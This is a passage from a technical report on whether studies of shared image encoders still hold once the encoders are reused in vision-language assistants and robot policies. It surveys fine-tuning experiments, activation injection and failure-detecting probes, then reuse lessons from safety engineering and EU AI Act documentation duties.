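The bias scores also depended on the images. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars, so a builder whose product receives a particular kind of image can't assume that the overall score applies to those images. But some of these reversals may be noise, since a group could have as few as about 100 images. Ferrara (2026) warns in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that comparing single bias scores produces false alarms in small groups, and recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

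A more direct test of transfer would measure bias in the patch tokens that each assistant receives, using the kinds of images the assistant will handle. It would also include many more than ten encoders, and could vary how many of the projector's training examples contradict the bias. If Salman and colleagues' explanation extends to assistants, the bias should persist most when few examples contradict it.

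## Robot policies: training comparisons and internal interventions

The ten assistants in that comparison kept their encoders frozen, so each contained the exact encoder the researchers had measured. Robot policies often perform much worse with a frozen encoder, so their builders have a stronger reason to change it. Once they do, the original measurements may no longer apply, and someone has to test whether they still hold.

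### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary assistants into robot policies as simply as they could. They added one token to the language model's input and a small network that converts this token's final vector into movements. They then trained each policy on robot demonstrations, either updating every weight or keeping the image encoder frozen. One of their tests was SimplerEnv, a simulation in which a robot arm does four tabletop tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

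Freezing the encoder during training lowered the success rate of a policy built on PaliGemma, Google's vision-language model with a SigLIP encoder, from 55.25% to 13.25%. The success rates of two policies built on Qwen2.5-VL fell by about half. Each figure comes from 96 trials, so chance might explain differences of about 10 percentage points, but not the 42-point drop in the PaliGemma policy.

Having fewer weights to train can't be the main reason that freezing the encoder lowers success. The larger Qwen policy still had 7.6 billion trainable weights with its encoder frozen, yet it succeeded in 25.5% of trials, compared with 48% for the smaller policy with all 3.8 billion weights trainable. Freezing the language model's word vectors instead of the encoder changed success by at most 3 percentage points.

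Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoders just needed to get used to simulated pictures. They first trained a Qwen3-VL assistant to predict robot actions from real photographs, then built a policy on it and kept the encoder frozen during the policy's own training. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7%, but only to 28.0% when the encoder had also been frozen in the first stage. Neither stage used simulated pictures, so the encoder must have learned something else that the policy needed. Zhang and colleagues think it was visual detail relevant to control, which answering questions about pictures doesn't require.

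The improved policy's encoder, like Gemma 3's, was frozen only during the last stage of training, so its weights differ from the public ones.

In two studies of smaller policies, freezing the vision encoder lowered performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a policy with 48.9 million weights around a DINOv2 encoder. On LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, it succeeded in 97.0% of trials with the encoder fine-tuned and 77.2% with it frozen. The frozen version did no better than a policy whose encoder was trained from random weights (78.1%). Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, found a similar gap with DINOv3 on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, but their language encoder worked equally well frozen. They suggest this is because the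 instructions were ordinary English, whereas web pictures don't contain the particular gripper, workspace and objects that a robot works with.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *MAPS*. They tested two policies, MiniVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter, that combine DINOv2 and SigLIP in the same way as OpenVLA, a widely used open policy with 7 billion weights. They did not run the freezing tests on OpenVLA itself. Their results are in the last two rows of the table.

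| Policy | Test | Success, encoder fine-tuned | Success, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on PaliGemma | SimplerEnv | 55.3% | 13.3% |
| Built on Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | SimplerEnv | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Built on Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | SimplerEnv | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| Compact policy with DINOv2 | LIBERO, four sets of ten tasks | 97.0% | 77.2% |
| Compact policy with DINOv3 | 18 kitchen tasks | 55.6% | 32.6% |
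| MiniVLA-OFT | SimplerEnv | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO, 90 tasks | 83.0% | 92.0% |

On SimplerEnv, the two studies' results differ much more for full fine-tuning than for frozen encoders. Zhang and colleagues' policies with frozen encoders succeeded in 13% to 28% of trials. Huang and colleagues' succeeded in 20% with both encoders frozen and in about 31% with only one frozen. On the same four tasks, full fine-tuning gave 47% to 56% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 13.5% in Huang and colleagues'. Freezing helped Huang and colleagues' MiniVLA-OFT mainly because full fine-tuning had worked so badly.

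Why it worked so badly is less clear. MiniVLA-OFT has a much smaller language model, with half a billion weights. Zhang and colleagues also searched for a good learning rate and reported the best result from several checkpoints, which favours their fine-tuned policies. Huang and colleagues' averages depend heavily on one task. With only SigLIP frozen, success at putting an eggplant in a basket rose from 2% to 90%, while success with the spoon and carrot fell.

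The LIBERO results are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues' action generator started from random weights, while VLA-Adapter started from a pretrained assistant, whose language model may have compensated for a frozen encoder. But Zhang and colleagues' policies also had pretrained language models, and freezing the encoder hurt their performance. VLA-Adapter's own results also seem inconsistent, since freezing both encoders raised success from 83% to 92%, but freezing SigLIP alone lowered it to 73%. Differences between training runs may explain some of these inconsistencies, and few of these studies repeated their runs.

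Huang and colleagues were mainly interested in unfamiliar objects and scenes, where a frozen encoder might keep knowledge that fine-tuning destroys. On variants of the SimplerEnv tasks with such objects and scenes, MiniVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 8.9% to 15.0% with both encoders frozen and to 33.6% with only DINOv2 frozen. This difference in focus can't explain the whole disagreement either, because Zhang and colleagues also tested policies on Calvin, a simulation whose test scene differs from the training scenes. There, freezing the encoder cut the average number of instructions the PaliGemma policy completed in a row, out of five, from 3.5 to 0.5.

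Fine-tuning the encoder seems to help when the rest of the training goes well, so builders who want a working policy will often ship a fine-tuned encoder that nobody has studied.

### Ways to keep the original encoder

Fine-tuning on robot data can destroy abilities that the encoder had before. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work, ReVLA, in which depth maps computed from OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder had lost most of their detail. A finding that the public DINOv2 represents depth well would therefore not have held for OpenVLA's fine-tuned copy. Another team found that in unfamiliar scenes, fine-tuned policies attended to irrelevant parts of the image.

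One compromise is to give the policy two copies of the encoder, one frozen and one trainable. This doubles the memory and computation needed for vision, but it keeps the studied encoder in the system. If the frozen copy gives a milk bottle and a detergent bottle clearly different vectors, the combined vectors from both copies also differ, whatever the trainable copy does. But a finding that the frozen copy's vectors lack some information may not hold for the combined vectors. Even if someone has removed all trace of printed words from the frozen copy's vectors, the trainable copy can still pass the words on.

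Huang and colleagues' own method, MAPS, uses a single encoder and limits how far its weights can move. After a training step, if the update's direction conflicts with staying near the original weights, MAPS pulls the weights part of the way back. The pull is strongest in DINOv2, weaker in SigLIP, and falls to zero in the language layers. On a real robot arm, success rose from 40% to 72.5% on four trained tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on variants with different objects or arrangements. Each figure comes from 40 trials.

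Weights can stay close to their original values even when the vectors do not, as the comparisons of fine-tuned language models showed. Huang and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, so anyone relying on an earlier finding about DINOv2 would still have to check that it holds for the new encoder's vectors.

### Does a better encoder make a better policy?

A good encoder might still make a good policy even if an old finding about the encoder no longer holds in detail. Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea on nine complete assistants. On Calvin, the assistants that were better at answering questions about pictures made better policies, but there was no apparent relation on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, came first on SimplerEnv and last on Calvin.

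Training an assistant in skills that seem useful for robots didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to point at locations, judge distances or answer questions about robot recordings. It got better at these skills, in one case by 60% on the skill's own test, but no policy built from a fine-tuned version beat the one built from the original model on the Calvin benchmark.

These comparisons change the language model along with the encoder. Sun and colleagues changed only the encoder and found that the choice made little difference after fine-tuning. Success rates ranged from 51.8% to 55.6% across four encoders, even though the largest had almost five times as many weights as the smallest. By contrast, the success rates of the frozen and fine-tuned versions of one encoder differed by 23 points.

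Zeng and She asked whether the best encoder for a small policy is also the best for a large one. They used grafting, in which a finished policy receives a new encoder and only a thin connecting layer is trained. The procedure was the same each time:

1. Remove the policy's own encoder and put a public one in its place, with its weights frozen.
2. Average neighbouring vectors until there are as many as the policy expects.
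3. Train one linear layer, for 2,000 steps, to convert them to the right size.
4. Compare the actions that the policy predicts with those of a human demonstrator in recordings held back from training.

The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted actions, so lower is better. "Spatial" and "object" are two sets of LIBERO tasks, and the errors are comparable only within a column.

| Encoder | SmolVLA, spatial | SmolVLA, object | π0.5, spatial | π0.5, object |
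|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2 | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |
| FastViT | 0.0929 | 0.0794 | 0.0283 | 0.0221 |
| RepViT | 0.1557 | 0.1351 | 0.0459 | 0.0357 |

SigLIP was best on SmolVLA, the smaller policy, in every run. On π0.5, DINOv2 did best on the spatial tasks, but its lead of 0.0011 is smaller than the typical variation between runs, and in one of the three runs the two encoders were practically tied. On the object tasks, three encoders were within 3% of each other. These results are weak evidence that the ranking reverses, but better evidence that a clear winner on a small policy may have no advantage on a large one.

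The worst encoder was the same in every column, so testing encoders on a policy that takes little compute to train might at least rule out bad ones. The comparison covered only four encoders, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

How the encoder was connected to the policy affected the error more than the choice between the two best encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. When Zeng and She ran each policy's own encoder through the averaging and the new linear layer, the error rose by about half on SmolVLA and fell by about half on π0.5. The errors with SigLIP and DINOv2 never differed by more than 8%. An encoder ranking obtained with one connection may therefore be weak evidence about a policy that uses another.

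These results all measure prediction error on recordings, not task success. The published policies had learned to control a different robot from the one in LIBERO, so they almost never completed a task there with any encoder. Prediction error is an imperfect substitute for task success because a running robot's mistakes accumulate and lead it to positions that the recordings don't contain.

Chen and colleagues' results show that relying on a measurement made without running the robot can lead to choosing the worse policy. They trained probes to predict the demonstrator's actions from the compressed image vectors that their policy uses. With a ResNet, an older type of image network, pretraining on ImageNet raised the share of variance the probe explained from 54% to 73%, but the policy's success rate fell from 82.1% to 74.5%.

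### Replaying one task's activations in another

Looking inside a finished policy avoids the problem of predicting it from its encoder. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did this with activation injection, which replaces a policy's internal vectors with ones recorded during another task. Suppose task A is putting soup in a basket and task B is putting a bowl on a plate. The experiment runs as follows:

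1. Let the policy complete task A, and record its vectors at chosen layers at every time step.
2. Start task B, with B's scene in front of the camera and B's instruction.
3. At each step $t$, overwrite the vectors at those layers with the ones from step $t$ of task A:

$$H_t^{B} \leftarrow H_t^{A}$$

4. Let the remaining layers produce a movement, and check whether it is closer to the policy's movement in A or in B.

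The researchers injected vectors into π0.5, overwriting two layers of the action expert, the part that plans the next 50 steps of movement. They left the image and instruction tokens unchanged. If the vectors encoded "put the soup in the basket", the policy might look for soup in the new scene. If they encoded "move to this position, then to that one", it would repeat the old path.

The policy repeated its path from task A. Over 1,968 episodes, its movement was closer to task A's than to task B's in 99.6% of time steps, excluding the few where it was about equally close to both. The policy completed task B only 2.6% of the time. Injecting random vectors of the same size did not have this effect, so disruption alone does not explain it.

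The result varied widely between policies. The figure for SmolVLA was 52.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Injection into SmolVLA's action expert gave 78.6%, while injection into its language-model part gave 25.6% and tended to make the robot stall. The figure for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 was 57.0% when Grant and colleagues compared the commanded actions, but only 6.7% when they compared the gripper's movement.

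The 99.6% result is also less surprising than it sounds. Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does for another model in the paper, these are the last two layers, and almost no computation remains in which the new scene could affect the movement. The policy would then repeat the old path even if it normally tracks objects very well. Halving the injection strength gave the same result, which suggests that the effect isn't due only to full replacement. Injecting at much earlier layers would be more informative.

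Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real robot arm running π0.5. Injecting the vectors for stacking blocks made the arm go for the blocks in all 26 trials, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. Injecting the soft-toy vectors when the instruction was to stack blocks made it go for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, the arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials.

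They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and released there. Before releasing, it had either picked up a wrong block that was in the way or closed its gripper on nothing. So the injected vectors contained positions rather than a reference to an object.

Without injection, the same policy went to the object's new position. The 50 trials show that the policy has already turned the image into coordinates by the last layers, but not that it ignores where objects are, since in normal use it computes new coordinates from each image.

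### Recognising an object and acting on its location

Tests that move objects provide better evidence that some policies ignore an object's position. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that changed objects' positions slightly while keeping them in plain view. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell to zero on every LIBERO task, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

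This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the encoder. Suppose that in every demonstration for the kitchen robot, the milk stands at the left end of the shelf. One policy learns to reach for the milk and another learns to reach for the left end. They make identical movements in all the demonstrations, so training gives no reason to prefer either, and they can contain exactly the same encoder. If the milk were moved to the right end, a probe on that encoder could decode its position perfectly in both policies, but only the first policy would reach for it there.

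So even if an encoder can recognise and locate an object, the policy may not use that information. In the terms used earlier, the component claim holds for both robots, but sufficiency fails for one of them. We can find out which one by moving the milk, but not by studying the encoder more closely.

Policies can learn to follow objects. Chen and colleagues trained their compact policy on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, then moved the cup or the plate by hand while the robot was working. The policy adjusted and finished the task in all 8 trials. The training data may explain the difference from the benchmark, since they covered 5,887 tasks, whereas LIBERO's demonstrations keep objects in nearly the same places. But the policies also differ in other ways, and nobody has run both tests on the same policy.

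### A warning about averaged tokens

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on robot policies. To save effort, a researcher might average a policy's vectors over the 50 action tokens before training the autoencoder. On π0.5, the resulting reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance, which is good by the usual measure. But when the policy ran on the reconstructed vectors, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

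The two figures are compatible because averaging discards the differences between tokens. If a plan is to move right for 25 steps and then left for 25, the average movement is zero. An autoencoder can reproduce that zero perfectly, but a robot that receives zero at every step doesn't move. In π0.5, averaging removed information about whether the robot was approaching an object, handling it or finishing.

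Averaging made no real difference to SmolVLA, however, and X-VLA did better with it. How the researchers put the reconstruction back into the network also mattered. When they applied it as a correction to the original vectors instead of replacing them, the collapse disappeared on some models. A researcher therefore has to run the policy with the reconstruction in place before trusting the dictionary.

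These autoencoders read the action expert, not the image encoder, but averaging an encoder's patch tokens would carry a similar risk. The average may still show that the picture contains milk, but no longer show where the milk is.

### Steering robots and changing their instructions

If a direction inside a policy controls a movement, changing the direction should change the movement. Grant and colleagues summarise several attempts to do this. In 2025, Häon and colleagues fixed the values of chosen neurons in OpenVLA and a version of π0, which changed how fast the robot moved and how high it lifted things. Others have since used features of π0.5 to influence which object the robot picks up when it has no instruction.

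The neurons and features are specific to each trained policy, so little of the work carries over to another policy with the same encoder. Steering a feature also can't show whether it stands for "the milk" or "the left end of the shelf" if the two always occurred together in training, since it may stand for both. When Grant and colleagues switched features off one at a time, 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations showed no change, depending on the model.

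Changing the instruction tests whether the policy uses it to choose among the things it sees. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded on 31.6% of LIBERO's object tasks but only 5.8% of its goal tasks, where the same scene allows ten different goals. When Chen and colleagues trained their policy without language, success on the goal tasks fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what random choice among ten goals would give, while success on the other task sets fell by at most 11 points. These policies seem to need the instruction mainly when the image doesn't determine the task.

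Robot policies may not use the words in an instruction as a person would. When Grant and colleagues told the policy π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a probe could distinguish different kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so the information had reached the policy's late layers without controlling its behaviour.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied smaller changes in wording. They altered LIBERO instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that isn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. For each change, they restored the original instruction's vectors at one layer at a time in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

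Both policies reacted strongly when an instruction reversed a direction, but weakly when it named an absent object. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym for an object that was present. This would be a bad sign for the kitchen robot, which should act differently when asked for something the kitchen doesn't have.

In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the robot's movement but barely changed CKA, which measures how similar two sets of vectors are. Checking only CKA after changing the policy could therefore miss some of the changes that affect movement most.

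Wulff and Cangelosi used recordings from LIBERO and always compared the predicted movement with the original demonstration. Their results show that words influence the movement, but not that the robot would go right when told "right". Much of the analysis relied on a fast approximation to restoring the vectors. For GR00T, the approximation had a correlation of 0.95 with the full method on the layers where they compared the two. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and the two methods differed on whether restoring the original direction words helped or hurt, so the findings about π0.5's individual layers are much less certain.

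### Probes that watch for failure

A builder who can't prove that a policy will work can still try to detect when it is failing. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5's language-model layers to estimate how much of the task remains. They used successful runs as training data, with a target of $1 - t/T$ at step $t$ of a $T$-step run, so the probe required no hand labeling or examples of failure.

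While the robot is working, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with what would be normal at that time:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set using data from successful runs.

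In simulation, the monitor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 91% of the time (an AUROC of 0.91). It did almost as well on tasks left out of the probe's training. At a threshold where 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, it caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

Some of this performance may come from elapsed time alone. A failed run usually continues until the time limit, and the expected amount remaining keeps falling throughout. At step 300 in the example, the formula gives an expected value of −0.5, so a probe that always reported 0.5 would produce a score of 1.0. In a successful run of 200 steps, the same probe would never score above 0.5. Comparing the monitor with a constant probe like this would show how much the policy's internal vectors contribute.

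On a real arm with six tasks, the probe's AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones was 0.78 overall. It was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, well below chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the picture to affect the policy's vectors much. But when they left that task out of the probe's training, the AUROC was 0.84. Each task had only 20 runs, so the single-task figures are probably unreliable.

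Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe on PaliGemma, the model from which π0.5 was built, before any robot training. This probe explained 69% of the variance in progress, compared with 83% for the probe on π0.5, and its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.88, compared with 0.93. So the shared model already contained much of the signal. But they trained this probe separately on PaliGemma's vectors and did not test it unchanged on π0.5. Reusing a study of the shared model would require the probe to transfer unchanged, and probes on language models often fail after fine-tuning.

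This monitor has no safety proof, unlike the one for the taxiing aircraft, which enforced an assumption that was enough to guarantee safety. It also detects only some kinds of failure. The probe can detect when a stuck robot falls behind schedule, but a robot that smoothly fetches the detergent instead of the milk may take the usual time, and the monitor would then raise no alarm.

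## Reused components in safety engineering and regulation

Engineers were reusing critical parts long before shared encoders existed, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows how a part that works in one system can destroy another. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the official inquiry, which Lions chaired.

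### The loss of the first Ariane 5

The rocket's guidance relied on an inertial reference system, a unit that measures orientation and movement. Its design was "practically the same" as the one on Ariane 4, the previous rocket, particularly in its software. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup. The failure went as follows:

1. A routine that aligns the unit before lift-off kept running during the flight, as it did on Ariane 4.
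2. The routine computed a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
3. The value was too large. Nothing in the software handled this error, so the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
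5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

On Ariane 4, the value could not get near the limit in the first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

The routine wasn't useful on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4, it let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation, but its developers kept the routine so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions presumes they didn't want to change something that worked.

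The engineers had also considered this type of error. They found seven variables that might cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they thought these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The inquiry found no evidence that they had used any trajectory data in this analysis. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier didn't test the unit on it. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units, partly because the team already considered the units fully qualified.

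Of the four conditions for transfer, only input coverage clearly failed. The claim that the unit gives correct data was true for Ariane 4's trajectories, but Ariane 5's were outside that set. Preservation held as far as the inquiry describes it, since the code that failed came from Ariane 4, but keeping the component unchanged did not prevent the failure.

Sufficiency concerns only what happens while the component claim holds, so this failure doesn't refute it. But the rest of the rocket was badly equipped to cope once the claim failed. The specification required the unit to shut down after any software error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and the backup would take over. The backup was identical and had the same design error, so it was no help. An agent has a similar weakness if the component that chooses its actions and the one that checks them share an encoder.

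Lions also criticises the unit's specification for leaving out the limits on its use that followed from how it was built. The board wanted it to be mandatory to state such limits for every mission-critical device. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, similarly conclude that software needs explicit contracts stating what each part requires and provides. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputes the claim that contracts would probably have prevented the loss. The inquiry's findings give some reason to doubt that claim, because a written limit of 32,767 helps only if someone compares it with the new trajectory, and the partners had left that trajectory out of the specification.

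### Parts developed for an unknown system

Car makers face this problem routinely, because suppliers sell the same microcontroller or communication software for many different vehicles. In the car safety standard ISO 26262, such a part is a "safety element out of context". Because the supplier doesn't know the final system, it assumes some safety requirements and develops the part to meet them.

ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains how this works for software. The supplier provides evidence that the part meets the assumed requirements, along with a safety manual. The manual lists the requirements and the "assumptions of use", the conditions that the customer has to satisfy. The customer then has to:

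- check that the assumed requirements match the ones derived from the actual vehicle
- make sure that every assumption of use is true
- add safety measures or choose another part if either check fails
- deal separately with any safety requirement that the part doesn't meet
- follow the safety manual, and justify any departure from it.

Customers can therefore reuse the supplier's evidence, but only together with work that each of them has to do again. ISO's *Road vehicles* contains the standard's informative, non-binding guidance on these parts. ISO has listed the 2018 edition for revision since July 2024.

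A part made for many customers usually has functions that some of them don't need. ZVEI advises customers to ensure that these functions stay inactive, for example by checking that their software calls only the functions it requires. Ariane 5's alignment routine was one such function. An encoder's functions are harder to separate. A kitchen robot may not need to read the word MILK, but its builder can't simply remove the encoder's ability to read, because no separate piece of code does the reading.

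In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues make the customer's checks more systematic by giving each part two kinds of contract. A strong contract states what must be true wherever the part is used, and a weak one adds a guarantee that applies only in some settings. For an encoder, a strong contract might require images of a certain size, while a weak one might guarantee a low error rate in good light. A builder whose robot works in the dark could still use the encoder but couldn't rely on that error rate.

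If an assumption turns out to be false, Šljivo and colleagues advise the builder to redesign the system, replace the part, or modify the part and reassess all its contracts. Under this rule, anyone who fine-tunes an encoder would need to recheck every finding about it.

The standard is harder to apply to perception than to ordinary software. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), ISO 26262 implicitly depends on engineers being able to specify everything a part should do, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. The nearest substitute is often a set of training images. The review still suggests the out-of-context workflow as a possible way to develop a perception component before the rest of the vehicle is known.

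In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that safety requirements for automated driving apply to the whole vehicle, while proposed safety arguments for perception apply to the component. Showing that a detector finds the required share of pedestrians, for example, does not by itself show that the vehicle will avoid hitting them. Salay and colleagues provide a template for an argument that connects the component's performance to the vehicle's safety. In this report's terms, they are asking engineers to argue explicitly for sufficiency.

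### Assumptions that researchers leave out

A builder can check only the assumptions someone has written down. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, such as robots and cars, which combine software with physical machinery. They collected 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them, and gave each assumption one or more labels.

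Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system, such as how it simplifies reality. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees. Papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the systems contained such networks.

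Another 10% of the labels concerned fixed resources that a guarantee assumes, including simulators, risk maps and pretrained embeddings. Li and colleagues warn that guarantees may fail if these resources don't suit the system in use, even when the model of the machinery is accurate. A shared encoder can easily become one of these assumed resources.

The survey records what papers leave out, but engineers may check things that their papers don't mention. Li and colleagues note that page limits may explain some of the omissions, and that their choice of papers probably under-represents work on perception. They may also have counted some assumptions about sensors or networks under their broadest label, which covers how a model simplifies the system.

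They recommend that researchers state how good perception must be for a guarantee to hold, such as the lowest acceptable detection rate, and show how the guarantee changes as that requirement is relaxed. They also want benchmarks in which only the neural network changes. The experiments that put a robust CLIP into an otherwise unchanged LLaVA come close to this, but they measure replies rather than test a guarantee.

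### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, argues against inferring a system's safety from claims about its parts. She writes that "safety is a system property, not a component property", and that accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software's developers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Making either more reliable would not have helped, because the fault was in how they interacted.

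Leveson also argues that a safe system can have unreliable parts if their failures don't lead to danger. A small example is the encoder that was right on only 80% of images but never steered the aircraft off the taxiway.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the argument to software in general. Software, which doesn't wear out as a valve does, usually causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. Leveson argues that most such losses come from mistakes in the requirements, such as wrong assumptions about the machinery or a failure to plan for some conditions. She also doubts that proofs are a remedy, writing in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

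Researchers in contract-based design can accept much of this. They start with a requirement for the whole system and look for component contracts that together ensure it, rather than inferring safety from the quality of the parts. *Pacti* (2023) supports this approach with software. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets and gives the key result that if every part fulfils its contract, whatever engineers have proved from the contracts also holds for the assembled system.

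For the Mars lander, the software's contract would include the assumption that a landing signal occurs only on the ground. The legs' contract would state that they can produce the signal while deploying. Combining the contracts would show that the software's assumption was false. So contracts can reveal a dangerous interaction between parts that both work as specified.

This reply works only if someone includes the noise in the legs' contract. A contract covers the quantities its writers thought relevant, and an accident may involve one they left out. The requirement for the whole system can also be wrong. In the running example, a robot that never confuses milk with detergent meets the requirement, but it can still pour milk over an electrical socket.

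The objection is stronger for a shared encoder than for a part designed together with its system. Whoever studies the encoder doesn't know which systems will use it, so they can't know which errors will be dangerous. Their findings can supply premises for a safety argument, but each system's builder has to work out which premises the argument needs.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some suppliers give information to those who build on their models. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. The provider's documentation has to let builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

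- the model's intended tasks and the types of system that can contain it
- its release date, licence and acceptable-use policy
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed for integration
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider curated them.

This would give a builder the version and part of the interface. Annex XII doesn't require error rates on particular kinds of image, or a list of modifications that would invalidate a test result. The general duty to explain limitations could cover some of this, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

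A stand-alone image encoder probably falls outside Article 53. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't mention encoders. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 produce vectors, so they don't meet the second condition. The guidelines allow exceptions for models with unusually general abilities, so one could argue that an encoder still qualifies.

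Even if these encoders counted as general-purpose models, Annex XII might not apply. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose "systemic risk". CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 are available under permissive licences. An assistant that contains one of them can itself be a general-purpose model, because it generates text. Its provider would then have to document the assistant, unless the same exemption applied.

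Another rule, Article 25, could apply to an encoder that a company sells for use in a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. It requires the component's supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This agreement comes closer to a car supplier's safety manual, because the parties can tailor the information to one system. But Article 25 also exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

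#### Responsibility after fine-tuning

The Commission's guidelines treat a builder that fine-tunes a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training computation. The builder's documentation duties as a model provider then cover only the modification. Below that threshold, the builder doesn't take on those duties but is still responsible for any AI system it puts on the market under its own name.

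The amount of computation used to modify a model is a convenient legal threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether earlier findings about the model still hold. FARE, a method that made CLIP resistant to tiny image changes, used well under 1% of CLIP's training computation, yet it more than halved CLIP's accuracy on satellite images. If CLIP were a general-purpose model under the Act, this modification would fall far below the threshold at which the researchers would have to document it.

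Article 53 of the Act has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Builders of high-risk systems can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text.

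### A specimen claim sheet

Someone who studies an encoder could publish a short sheet that works like a safety manual, whether or not the law requires it. The example below covers the case of the detergent bottle marked MILK. The encoder is real and the interface is LLaVA's, but the test and its results are invented.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Version | OpenAI's CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches and 336-by-336-pixel images, identified by a checksum of its weights file. The sheet includes the image-preparation code. |
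| Interface | The 576 patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, each with 1,024 numbers. The class token is not included. |
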